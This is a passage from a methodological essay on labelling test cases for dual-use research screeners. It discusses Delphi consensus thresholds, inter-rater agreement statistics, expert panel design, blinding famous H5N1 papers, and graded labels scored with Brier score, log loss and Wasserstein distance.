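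The method has no standard threshold. Schifano and Niederberger examined 287 Delphi studies in the health sciences and found that most defined consensus as a percentage of agreement. The usual thresholds were 70%, 75% and 80%, with a median of 75%, but they ranged from 40% to 100%. In three of the earlier reviews summarized in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, fewer than half the studies had set their threshold in advance. Someone who chooses a threshold after seeing the votes can decide whether a 12–6 case stays in the test, so builders should set it beforehand.

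A more serious objection is that the Delphi rounds themselves produce the agreement. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that opinions in RAND's experiments usually converged markedly from one round to the next. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND published, called the result "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He argued that the method did not meet scientific standards for questionnaires, but acknowledged that he had not surveyed all its applications or proved that most Delphi results were unreliable.

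Later experiments support part of his charge. Schifano and Niederberger cite one in which participants were more likely to move toward the group's opinion when the summary showed more than 75% agreement. They add that some experts may go along with the majority just to finish the study. But people may also change their answers for a good reason, such as learning a fact they had missed. Several NSABB members had misunderstood how lethal Fouchier's virus was, and a summary of their colleagues' reasons might have corrected them.

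On a panel of 18, two changed votes can turn a 12–6 split into 14–4 and move a case past a 75% agreement threshold. A builder who uses Delphi labels should therefore keep the first-round answers, which the experts gave before seeing the group's, and ask anyone who switches to explain why. Dropouts also matter, since a panel can approach consensus just because dissenters stop replying.

### Language models and a surgical consensus

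*Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether language models can reproduce the result of a Delphi survey. In the survey, 77 spine surgeons had judged what research papers on one kind of operation should always report. Items that at least 75% of the surgeons endorsed counted as strong agreement, and items that reached at least 66% in a later round counted as moderate agreement. Under those rules, a 12–6 vote would be a moderate agreement instead of a contested case.

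The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that papers should report each of 166 of the items. The models ranked the items in roughly the same order as the surgeons. The rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.71, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

The three models did much worse at placing items in the right category. Each matched the surgeons' category (strong, moderate or no consensus) on about 51% of the items. A program that strongly agreed with every item would have matched 49%, because 82 of the 166 items had strong consensus. All three models endorsed 31 items that fewer than half the surgeons supported, while only one item clearly went the other way. If the researchers had kept only the 82 items with strong consensus, the program that agreed with everything would have scored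 100%, and the models' tendency to agree too readily would not have shown.

Part of the problem was the cutoff the researchers chose. When they counted only the highest answer as strong agreement, Gemini 3 Pro's score on a chance-corrected measure of agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.50. The wording of the prompt also affected the answers. Asking for a single digit and telling the models not to decline reduced the share of answers in the top two categories by 30 percentage points for GPT-5.2 but by only 2.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

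The most useful lesson for dual-use screening is that a program can rank cases sensibly and still misjudge which ones experts consider settled. A builder should test these abilities separately, because a screener that ranks well may only need a different cutoff. The direction of the error may be different in dual-use screening. A model faces no penalty for agreeing that a paper should report one more detail, whereas a screener trained to be cautious might flag too many papers instead of approving too many.

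The comparison is also limited because İyigün and colleagues asked the models for their own opinions, so the results do not show how well the models could have predicted disagreement if asked to. The survey's "no consensus" items included some that most of the surgeons did not endorse, such as one with only 30% support. On a yes-or-no question about publication, 30% in favor would mean 70% against, a wider margin than NSABB's 12–6 vote. The models also showed little sign of having memorized the survey, while any current model has probably been trained on text about the H5N1 papers.

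### Reporting clear and contested cases separately

Consensus cases should be used to check that a screener gets clear cases right. They should include both clearly concerning and clearly harmless work, since otherwise a program that always gives the same answer can pass. The famous studies offer almost no usable cases of clearly concerning work. The manuscripts that NSABB unanimously opposed publishing in full in 2011 would qualify, but the public has never seen them.

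An invented test with 30 clear and 10 contested cases shows why the results should stay apart. Here the contested cases have majority labels.

| | Clear cases matched | Contested cases matched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener A | 30 of 30 | 4 of 10 | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Screener B | 27 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 34 of 40 (85%) |

Screener B gave three answers that almost no reviewer would defend. Screener A disagreed with the majority of experts only where a substantial minority did too, so its lower score on contested cases may not be a fault. Its perfect score on the 30 clear cases leaves some doubt about its accuracy, because a screener with a true error rate of almost 10% would get all 30 right about one time in twenty.

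Builders should publish the consensus threshold, the panel's makeup and the number of cases that failed to reach consensus, and keep those cases in the file. For example, *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a Delphi study with a threshold of 85%, reported the statements without consensus as areas of divergence.

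## Asking a new expert panel

Few of the famous studies have a vote count like NSABB's, so a test builder who wants expert labels usually has to collect them. A new panel can judge the same text the screener is given and answer the exact question being tested. It also costs far more than looking up a past decision, and several published tests of screeners have relied on less.

### The labels behind existing screeners

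*Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications* (Caswell, Ting and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Illinois, describes an early test that relied on one expert's judgment. The researchers trained four simple programs to recognize DURC from the words in a paper's title and abstract. The university supplied 272 abstracts that the expert had sorted into "not DURC", "potential DURC" and "DURC", and the researchers merged the last two groups into a single positive class. The two best programs found about 90% of the positives. After the researchers simplified the word data, fewer than 30% of the negatives were wrongly flagged.

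These figures measure how well the programs copied one expert. That expert also supplied the keywords used to find DURC papers, including everyday words such as "improve" and "stable", so the programs might have learned only those keywords. The researchers checked this by removing the keywords and concluded that the remaining words were critical to the programs' performance. The slides mention no second expert, so readers can't tell how many of the 272 labels another specialist would have changed.

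Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, but without a large human check. They used a keyword filter to narrow 52,713 papers on the biology preprint server bioRxiv to 2,361. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, nine of them for DURC. They repeated the scoring three times in all, with the criteria in a different order each time, and flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

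To test the scores, they added 500 biology preprints that the keyword filter had rejected and 500 random preprints from a server used mostly for other sciences. The two groups averaged 0.02 and 0.001 across the criteria, compared with 1.16 for the papers that had passed the filter. The scoring can therefore separate papers that mention dangerous pathogens from papers about something else. It is still unknown how many of the 232 flagged papers an expert would have flagged.

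Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, used a large collection of coronavirus papers to test a filter meant to clean a language model's training data. A filter's removal rate has the same limitation as Sharma and colleagues' 232 flags, because it shows how many papers the filter removed but not how many deserved removal.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

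Sharma and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1's three runs with one another using Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when answers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. No criterion reached 0.80, and fewer than half reached 0.67. The paper also gives several criteria different names in its definitions and its table of alphas, so it is hard to tell which kinds of concern produced the most consistent answers.

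A low alpha shows that a screener makes errors, because if it gives the same abstract a 1 and then a 4, at least one score is wrong. A high alpha is much less informative. A program that scored papers by the length of their titles would give identical scores every time and have an alpha of 1. Repeated runs of one model share its training and prompt, so they also share its mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues' results show that two models can each be consistent and still give very different scores. They also scored 1,000 screened preprints with GPT-OSS 120B, another OpenAI model, and its average score was 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. Neither model was clearly more consistent, since GPT-OSS had the higher alpha on eight criteria and GPT-4.1 on nine. At least one of them is badly miscalibrated, and identifying which requires labels from outside the models, because comparing each model with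 itself only measures its consistency.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

The same statistics are more useful when applied to human reviewers, because a builder can tell from low agreement that the labels depend on who was asked.

| | Reviewer B: DURC | Reviewer B: not DURC |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: DURC | 3 | 2 |
| Reviewer A: not DURC | 1 | 4 |

They agree on seven of the ten papers, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, which compares two reviewers, corrects for this:

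κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Reviewer A answers "DURC" on 50% of papers and reviewer B on 40%. If they answered at random at those rates, they would both choose "DURC" on 20% of papers (0.5 × 0.4) and both choose "not DURC" on 30% (0.5 × 0.6), so chance agreement is 50%. Their observed agreement is 70%, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.40.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

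α = 1 − *observed disagreement* / *expected disagreement*

The observed disagreement is 0.30. The expected disagreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all 20 differ. Nine of the answers are "DURC" and 11 are "not DURC", so this probability is 2 × 9 × 11 / (20 × 19), or 0.52. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.52, or 0.42. The two statistics nearly match in this small example, but alpha suits a panel better because it works with any number of reviewers, allows for missing answers, and can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a greater disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2.

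A kappa of 0.40 is not unusual for careful work. In *ROBoto2* (2025), two people used a detailed standard form, with help from a language model, to assess possible bias in 20 clinical trial reports. Each answered 440 questions, and their kappa was 0.40.

Dual-use specialists did somewhat better on a recent set of papers. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, examined 22 studies of viruses to see which met the US definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. According to *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a blog post whose writer has long worked with several members of the team, three biodefense professionals with more than 15 years' experience each judged the papers. They agreed that 9 were dangerous and 6 were not, and split on the other 7. If they all answered yes or no, two of them agreed on about 79% of the papers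 on average, and alpha was between 0.56 and 0.58, below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. On papers like these, a screener that copied one of the three perfectly would match another only about 79% of the time. A screener tested on one person's labels, as in the Sandia study, could therefore score much better or worse if a different expert supplied the labels.

Percentage agreement is misleading when positives are rare, as they are in ordinary manuscripts. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 1,000 manuscripts and have 5 in common. They agree on 99% of the manuscripts, almost all of them harmless, but kappa is only 0.49. *From API to Action* found the same pattern among language models that extracted facts from clinical trial records. On one yes-or-no question, the models agreed 99.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. On another, every model that answered gave the same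 answer, so kappa could not be calculated because there was no variation. A builder should therefore report the raw counts alongside kappa.

### What happened when experts reviewed the same projects

Greene and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on how a new panel would behave. In 2021 they collected reviews of four past iGEM projects, which a separate group of experts had picked as deserving review but likely to divide opinion. Each project received 8 to 11 expert reviews and 27 to 30 student reviews.

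The experts' risk ratings varied so much that three of the four project averages were statistically indistinguishable. On two projects, the ratings covered four of the scale's five points. The exception was the fungus for killing cockroaches, which had the lowest average, 1.6. None of the experts who reviewed it wanted to stop it, but iGEM's organizers, who knew how the team had handled the project, consider it a near miss. A builder would label it "low risk" based on the panel's ratings and something more worrying based on the organizers' view. The panel's low average doesn't rule out the organizers' view, but nothing in the record confirms it.

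The experts also disagreed about what to do. When the researchers reduced the answers on eight possible measures to yes or no, two randomly chosen experts agreed about 60% of the time. Agreement was 81% on changing or stopping a project, mainly because few experts wanted either, but only 53% on the milder measures.

Sixty percent agreement is barely better than chance. The experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight measures, or about 30%. Two people who endorsed measures at random at that rate would agree about 58% of the time, so the experts' 60% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.05. The calculation is crude because it pools all the projects and measures, but it suggests that a single expert's list of recommended measures would make a very poor label.

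Greene and colleagues expected experts' answers to vary less than students', but found no evidence that they did. The study had so few experts per project that it could have missed a modest difference. On the broader question of how much synthetic biology could be DURC, however, the experts' answers varied significantly more than the students'.

Some of the disagreement may have come from the wording of the instructions. The largest gap between the groups was over a project to make psilocybin, a hallucinogenic drug, in bacteria. Students gave it an average risk of 3.5 and experts 1.8. Greene and colleagues suggest that the groups may have differed on whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. One sentence in a new panel's instructions could settle this.

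Longer forms may not help much. The students rated each project twice, before and after working through questions from the government's guide to DURC reviews, and their average ratings hardly changed. The experts rated each project only once, so the study cannot show whether the questions would have changed their ratings.

Greene and colleagues give three reasons why real reviews might vary less than theirs. iGEM's rules exclude the most dangerous pathogens, so the projects were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. The reviewers worked alone, whereas institutions use groups that can pool their knowledge. The reviewers also could not ask the project teams questions, and several complained that they lacked information. The first reason matters little to a test builder, because the famous contested cases are borderline too. The other two are reasons to let panel members discuss the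 cases and to give them more information about each one.

### How many reviewers a panel needs

Greene and colleagues estimated how often a group of five reviewers, the smallest that US policy allows, would include nobody who wanted to stop a project. Two of the eight experts who reviewed a crop-protection project wanted to stop it. If 25% of all experts would stop it, the chance that five randomly chosen reviewers include none of them is (1 − 2/8)⁵, or 23.7%. One of eight wanted to stop the psilocybin project, so the same chance there is (1 − 1/8)⁵, or 51.3%.

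Those decimals are more precise than the data allow, because they come from two votes in one case and one in the other. With eight reviewers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of experts who wanted to stop the crop project runs from about 3% to 65%. The chance that a panel of five would include none of them is then anywhere from 0.5% to 85%. For the psilocybin project, that chance is anywhere from 2% to 98%. The method is still useful for planning if the builder chooses in advance how small a minority the panel should include.

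| Share of experts who hold the view | Chance that a panel of five misses it | Panel size for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| One-third, as in NSABB's 12–6 vote | 13% | 8 |
| 25% | 24% | 11 |
| 12.5% | 51% | 23 |

If a view is missing from the panel, that can also affect how the remaining members vote. Greene and colleagues note that people who already agree tend to become more certain when they discuss a question, which psychologists call group polarization. They add that this would fit anecdotal reports of institutional groups approving nearly every project.

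Panels of the right size require many experts. Twenty cases with 11 reviewers each require 220 reviews. Greene and colleagues' experts completed about 36 reviews in total, an average of two each, so at that rate a builder would need 110 experts. Labeling a few important cases well is probably better than giving every case a panel of three.

### Why a model of reviewer errors can mislead

When a panel is divided, a builder may want to work out which reviewers are probably right. The usual choice is a statistical model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, with anesthetists' assessments of patients as their example. The model assumes that every case has a true answer that nobody can observe directly, and that each reviewer has a fixed chance of answering "no" when the truth is "yes" and another of answering "yes" when the truth is "no". It also assumes that reviewers make their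 errors independently.

The calculation starts with the vote shares as a first guess at the true answers and uses them to estimate how often each reviewer errs. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be true, giving more weight to reviewers who seem accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose two reviewers who are each right 60% of the time answer "not DURC", and a third who is right 90% of the time answers "DURC". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of DURC are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the probability of DURC under the model is 80%.

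This is reasonable for factual questions, such as whether earlier papers had already described a method, because some reviewers know the literature better than others. Even on these questions, reviewers' errors may not be independent. If several panel members misread the same unclear passage, as some NSABB members apparently did with Fouchier's original manuscript, the model will count their shared mistake as separate pieces of evidence.

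The model fails more seriously when reviewers agree on the facts but differ in how much risk they accept. For example, five reviewers might read 30 papers, 10 each with low, moderate and high risk. All five would publish the low-risk papers and withhold the high-risk ones, but three would publish the moderate-risk papers for their benefits and two would not.

On the moderate-risk papers the vote is 3 to 2, so the calculation starts with a 60% probability that "publish" is the true answer. Because the three lenient reviewers always vote together, they look accurate and the two strict ones look error-prone. The probability rises to 87% after one round and close to 100% after a few more. If a strict reviewer replaced one of the lenient ones, the vote would be 2 to 3, and the same calculation would give a probability close to 100% that the true answer is "do not publish". The choice of one reviewer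 can therefore reverse the result, and in both cases the calculation turns a narrow difference in values into near certainty.

A builder can guard against this by using the model only on factual questions. Greene and colleagues recommend that review forms ask each reviewer for an overall score, the specific harm they have in mind, and how it would come about. With those answers, a builder can see whether two reviewers expect different harms or tolerate the same harm differently. A builder can also look at the pattern of votes. Careless mistakes should go in both directions, but a reviewer who is consistently stricter than the others probably has a different standard.

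### Choosing the members and the question

The panel should first receive precise, separate questions about category, risk and action. If the test uses today's US policy, the builder can copy the question the government will put to its own independent review body. According to ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), that body reviews potential cases to make sure they do not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

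Panelists need the full definition, because shorter versions leave out conditions. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the policy's phrase about enhancing an agent "in ways that make it more dangerous", but the policy also requires significant consequences for society, which that phrase doesn't mention. Even the full text may need worked examples. Godbold and colleagues write that NIH-funded researchers and NIH's policy office have reportedly struggled to apply the criteria uniformly.

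Most organizers choose panel members for expertise alone. For contested cases the builder should also choose them by standpoint, since the WHO consultation and NSABB reached opposite conclusions about the same H5N1 manuscripts partly because different kinds of people attended. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023) describe a precedent in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, a workshop that deliberately brought together scientists with varied opinions on such experiments. The participants still agreed on five findings.

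A short questionnaire sent before the invitations can show where candidates stand. Greene and colleagues asked their participants whether synthetic biologists are generally too cautious or too careless about risk. Among the students, 29% answered "too cautious". None of the experts did, and all of them came from the United States, Canada or Europe. Experienced dual-use reviewers may be right that synthetic biologists are generally not too cautious, but people who consider such research dangerous are probably more likely to become dual-use reviewers. A panel made up only of these reviewers would leave out a view that is fairly common among young researchers in the field.

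Choosing panelists by standpoint can skew the vote shares. If the builder reserves a third of the seats for critics of a type of research, a one-third vote against publication reflects the invitations as much as expert opinion. Before scoring a screener against vote shares, the builder then has to reweight the votes using an outside estimate of how common each standpoint is among experts.

People with a stake in the case should give evidence instead of voting. For the famous studies, that includes the scientists who did the work, their funders, and anyone who sat on the original boards or campaigned about the outcome. In a small field this may exclude some of the best-informed people from voting, but the panel can still read what they wrote at the time.

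### Preparing the file and collecting the votes

Each panelist should read the same version of the case as the screener, with the facts, policy and options as they stood on its date. For Fouchier's revised paper, the panel can't go back to 2012 to question the scientists, but the builder can include the answers they gave on the record. Greene and colleagues suggest adding public information about who might misuse the work, such as how many people have the necessary skills. The builder should list whatever is missing from the file, including the classified briefing.

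The order in which panelists give their opinions also matters. Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers first reflect in private and then each present their initial thoughts in full before any discussion. This stops the group from settling on the first idea mentioned and makes it harder for confident or senior members to dominate. A test builder should go further and collect a written rating with reasons from every panelist before anyone speaks. After the discussion, the panelists rate the case again in private.

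As with a Delphi study, the builder should keep both sets of ratings. The first set contains independent opinions, so it is the right one for calculating kappa or alpha and for estimating how widely experts differ. The second set may be better informed, but its ratings are no longer independent.

The case and the question must stay the same between the two rounds. *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship* surveyed journal editors in several rounds, and 16 of 61 statements failed to reach consensus at first. The organizers revised those statements as the editors suggested, reworded others and added three. After the next round, only five statements lacked consensus. This is a sensible way to write guidelines that editors can accept, but in a screener test, rewording a question until people agree replaces the contested case with an easier one.

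İyigün and colleagues conclude from their surgical study that current language models cannot replace a formal consensus process for telling endorsed statements from contested ones, which is this panel's purpose. This is a reason not to use several models as the panel to save money. Models from different companies may also share much of their training data, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their opinions separately.

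### Comparing the screener with the panel

A builder who has labels from several reviewers can treat the screener as one more panelist. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) did this with language models that extracted information from cancer research papers. The researchers measured agreement among three experts on each question, then added a model's answers and measured it again. They reasoned that adding a model that performs at the experts' level should leave overall agreement unchanged or raise it.

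The approach avoids declaring one answer correct, but its results are unstable with so few people. When three experts agree and the model does not, the share of agreeing pairs falls from 100% to 50%. The researchers had started with Krippendorff's alpha and found that a single different response could change it a lot, even though at least two of the three experts agreed on 92% of the multiple-choice questions. The test also favors a screener that always repeats the most common answer, because this raises agreement even on cases where the minority has noticed something important.

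When the screener and the panel disagree, sometimes the panel is wrong. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) studied language models that help researchers choose papers for literature reviews, and the models flagged some studies that people had wrongly excluded. A builder should therefore have someone re-examine the disagreements without telling them which answer came from the screener and which from the panel. But checking only the disagreements can only raise the screener's score, because it misses cases where both made the same mistake. The builder should also re-examine a random sample of the cases where they agree.

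### What blinding cannot do for famous papers

Greene and colleagues could hide the identity of their projects because few people remember an old student competition entry. The H5N1 and horsepox papers cannot be hidden this way, because any virologist or biosecurity specialist will recognize them from the first paragraph, even without the names, and will remember that they were published. Asking panelists to ignore what they know does not remove hindsight bias.

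Disguising the science doesn't solve the problem either. If a builder changed the virus, the animals and the results until nobody recognized the paper, the panel would be judging a different study, and its label would apply only to that study. Suitable panelists who have never heard of the dispute would also be hard to find, because someone who works on dual-use research and doesn't know the ferret papers may not be qualified to judge them.

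Panelists also know what else has happened since. People who lived through the COVID-19 pandemic may judge the danger of a new respiratory virus, or the value of research on one, differently than they would have in 2012. A panel that meets now can therefore show what today's experts would advise on the file from March 2012, but not what a better-run NSABB would have decided.

Some blinding is still worthwhile. The builder can hide the screener's answer from the panelists and hide their votes from one another until the first ratings are in. The file can also leave out the historical board's reasons, though some panelists will remember them. After the first rating, each panelist should say whether they recognized the paper, what they recall of the outcome, and whether they ever took a public position on it.

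The builder can then mix the famous papers with obscure ones that raise similar issues. If panelists are consistently less worried about the famous papers than about obscure ones with comparable risks and benefits, a likely reason is that they know nothing terrible followed the famous ones. Keyword searches are a poor way to find the obscure papers. Godbold and colleagues identified 62 papers in which scientists gave one microbe a harmful ability taken from another, and only about a dozen used the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract.

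## Scoring against the spread of expert opinion

When a panel is divided, a test builder can keep the votes as a graded label, which records the share of reviewers behind each answer, rather than reduce them to a single answer. The test then measures how closely the screener predicts those shares. NSABB's 12–6 vote on Fouchier's revised paper becomes 0.67 for publication on the board's conditions and 0.33 against.

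Graded labels keep contested cases in the test without rewarding a screener for certainty about a paper that divided eighteen experts. The builder has to word the question to match the labels, for example "What share of qualified reviewers would recommend publishing this paper?" The score then measures how well the screener predicts expert opinion, not whether it judges the research correctly.

### Brier score and log loss

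The two usual scores compare the prediction with the vote of one reviewer drawn at random. Let *p* be the screener's probability that this reviewer favors publication, and let *y* be 1 if the reviewer does and 0 if not. The Brier score is the squared error, (*p* − *y*)². Log loss is −ln *p* if the reviewer favors publication and −ln(1 − *p*) if not. Lower is better for both.

If a share *q* of the reviewers favors publication, the average scores over all possible draws are:

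Expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

Expected log loss = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The first formula simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The screener cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Log loss reaches its minimum where *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which also happens only when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call such scores strictly proper. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that under such a score, a model gets the best expected result if and only if its stated probabilities match the true ones. A screener therefore cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

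The table gives the scores for a share of two-thirds.

| Screener's probability for publication | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.333 | 0.868 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.637 |
| 0.90 | 0.277 | 0.838 |
| 0.99 | 0.327 | 1.542 |
| 1 | 0.333 | Infinite |

A screener that answers 0.9 agrees with the majority but scores worse than one that always answers 0.5. A prediction of 1 gets the same Brier score as a prediction of 0.33, which favors the minority view. The prediction of 1 also has infinite log loss, because it gives zero probability to the view that six reviewers took. A builder who uses log loss has to cap the answers, for example at 0.01 and 0.99, and the choice of cap then affects the results. The Brier score is probably the better default for a small test, since one extreme answer can't outweigh all the others.

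A perfect prediction scores 0.222 on this case but 0 on Kawaoka's revised paper, on which the board was unanimous. Average scores are therefore comparable only between screeners tested on the same cases. The builder can also subtract *q*(1 − *q*) from each case's score, which leaves the squared distance between the prediction and the share.

Some measures that seem reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and the reviewer's vote, rather than the squared difference, a prediction of 0.67 would receive an average penalty of 0.44 and a prediction of 1 only 0.33. A screener would then minimize its average penalty by predicting the likely majority vote with certainty.

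### How much eighteen votes can tell

If the eighteen voters were a random sample of all qualified experts, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a share estimated from few observations, would run from about 0.44 to 0.84. The vote would therefore be compatible with a small majority of all experts opposing publication, and it would not show that a screener predicting 0.67 estimates expert opinion more accurately than one predicting 0.8.

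The board's members were not a random sample. The government appointed them to cover several fields, including security and law, and only those who took part in the meeting voted. They had also heard the same presentations and discussed the papers together, so their votes were not independent. The Wilson interval doesn't account for any of this, so it understates the uncertainty about expert opinion.

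Smaller panels give less precise labels. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) notes that the number of people asked limits the values a graded label can take. An odd-sized panel, for example, cannot split evenly. Chance differences in which experts are chosen matter more. If two-thirds of all experts favor publication, the share on a randomly drawn panel will typically miss that figure by about 11 percentage points with 18 members and 21 with five. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) warns that three to five annotators, the people who label examples for a dataset, may be too few for learning how opinion is distributed in a larger group.

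### How language researchers came to keep disagreement

Most research on graded labels comes from language processing, where annotators often disagree about whether a comment is abusive or a joke is ironic. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues surveyed this work, along with similar work on images, in *Learning from Disagreement* (2021). According to *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), they found four main approaches: merging the answers into one label, dropping items with high disagreement, predicting the distribution of answers, and training a model on single labels and distributions together. Majority labels are an example of the first approach, consensus thresholds of the second, and graded labels of the third.

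An earlier dataset had shown how unreliable a narrow majority can be. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new answers for each of 4,645 examples from existing datasets. In about two-thirds of the examples, the original five annotators had split 3–2 over whether, given a short text, a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. With 100 annotators, the most popular answer changed in 25% of these examples from one dataset and 32% of those from another.

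One example describes a woman wearing headphones. Three of the first five annotators thought it definitely followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the next 100 thought it did not. The annotators were paid online workers who answered within seconds, so the rates may not carry over to experts who spend hours on a manuscript. Even so, a builder should not treat a 3–2 vote as a reliable guide to what most experts think.

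The opinions of the larger groups were repeatable. Nie and colleagues asked another 100 people about a sample of the examples and compared the two groups with a distance measure that runs from 0 to 1. The groups were between 0.04 and 0.07 apart, while every language model tested was more than 0.2 away from the human answers. On two of the three sets of examples, the model that was worst at predicting the majority answer came closest to the human distribution by a second measure. Those models date from 2018 and 2019, so the size of the gap is out of date, but a builder still needs to measure separately how well a model predicts the majority and how well it predicts the spread.

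Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, objected that a distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are. Their system predicts how each annotator in a dataset would judge a new comment, and lets the user choose the makeup of a "jury" whose predicted votes decide the outcome. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries to identify toxic comments, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The system can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse a decision. NSABB voted 12–6 to publish Fouchier's paper, so the smallest such change would have been replacing four members of the majority with opponents, making the vote 8–10.

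### Results since 2025

Since 2021, researchers have run a series of public competitions called Learning with Disagreements. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third, which drew entries from 15 teams. One task was to predict the distribution of answers to each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer.

The organizers used cross-entropy, a form of log loss, in earlier rounds but dropped it because later research found that it behaved counterintuitively. For unordered answers they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share of each answer. For rating scales they used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the ratings are.

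Wasserstein distance, the second measure, would suit risk ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose half of a panel rates a paper 2 and the other half rates it 3. A screener that predicts only 4s and one that predicts only 5s have the same Manhattan distance from the panel, because neither predicts a rating that the panel gave. Their Wasserstein distances are 1.5 and 2.5, so the first screener scores better because its predictions are closer to the panel's ratings.

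The best systems in the first task all beat a simple program that gave every item the most common distribution in the training data.

| What annotators judged | Distance used | Best system | Most common distribution | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Irony, yes or no | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Similarity of two questions, rated −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
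| Whether a statement follows from a text | Manhattan, adapted | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

The rows use different scales, so only figures within a row are comparable. The irony task most resembles a vote on publication. The best system's Manhattan distance of 0.422 on that task means it missed the share of "yes" answers by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 points for the simple program. Part of that error was unavoidable, because each item had only about five annotators. If 30% of all possible annotators would call a post ironic, a system that correctly predicted 30% would still miss the share among five annotators by about 17 points on average.

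Predicting individual annotators' answers was harder. On irony, the best system got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent answer. No other team did significantly better than that simple strategy. Yet the top three teams in the first task all predicted individual answers and then combined them into a distribution. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which showed a language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers.

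A dual-use screener could hardly copy that method. Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in its training data, so the teams could learn from each annotator's past answers. The experts in Greene and colleagues' study completed only about two reviews each, so a screener would have to predict their votes with almost no record of their earlier judgments. Leonardelli and colleagues say their competition did not test that ability.

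Newer studies suggest that the spread of votes also helps in training. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports that models trained on majority labels did substantially worse under strictly proper scores than models trained on the full distribution. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), researchers trained a model to find arguments with an unstated part. Annotators disagreed most on implicit arguments, and keeping the spread of votes raised the share of these that the model found from 0.608 to 0.706. The researchers call the result preliminary because the two versions of the model also had different training objectives.

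A builder can't get the spread of expert opinion more cheaply by running a language model many times and counting its answers. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites recent research that found distributions made this way only partly match human disagreement and differ from model to model.

Researchers sometimes use "soft label", the usual term for a graded label, to mean something other than a vote share. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, uses Dawid and Skene's estimate of how likely each answer is to be true as one version of its soft labels. That estimate can turn a 3–2 split over values into near certainty, so a builder who wants to preserve disagreement should use the raw votes.

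### The screener as one more panel member

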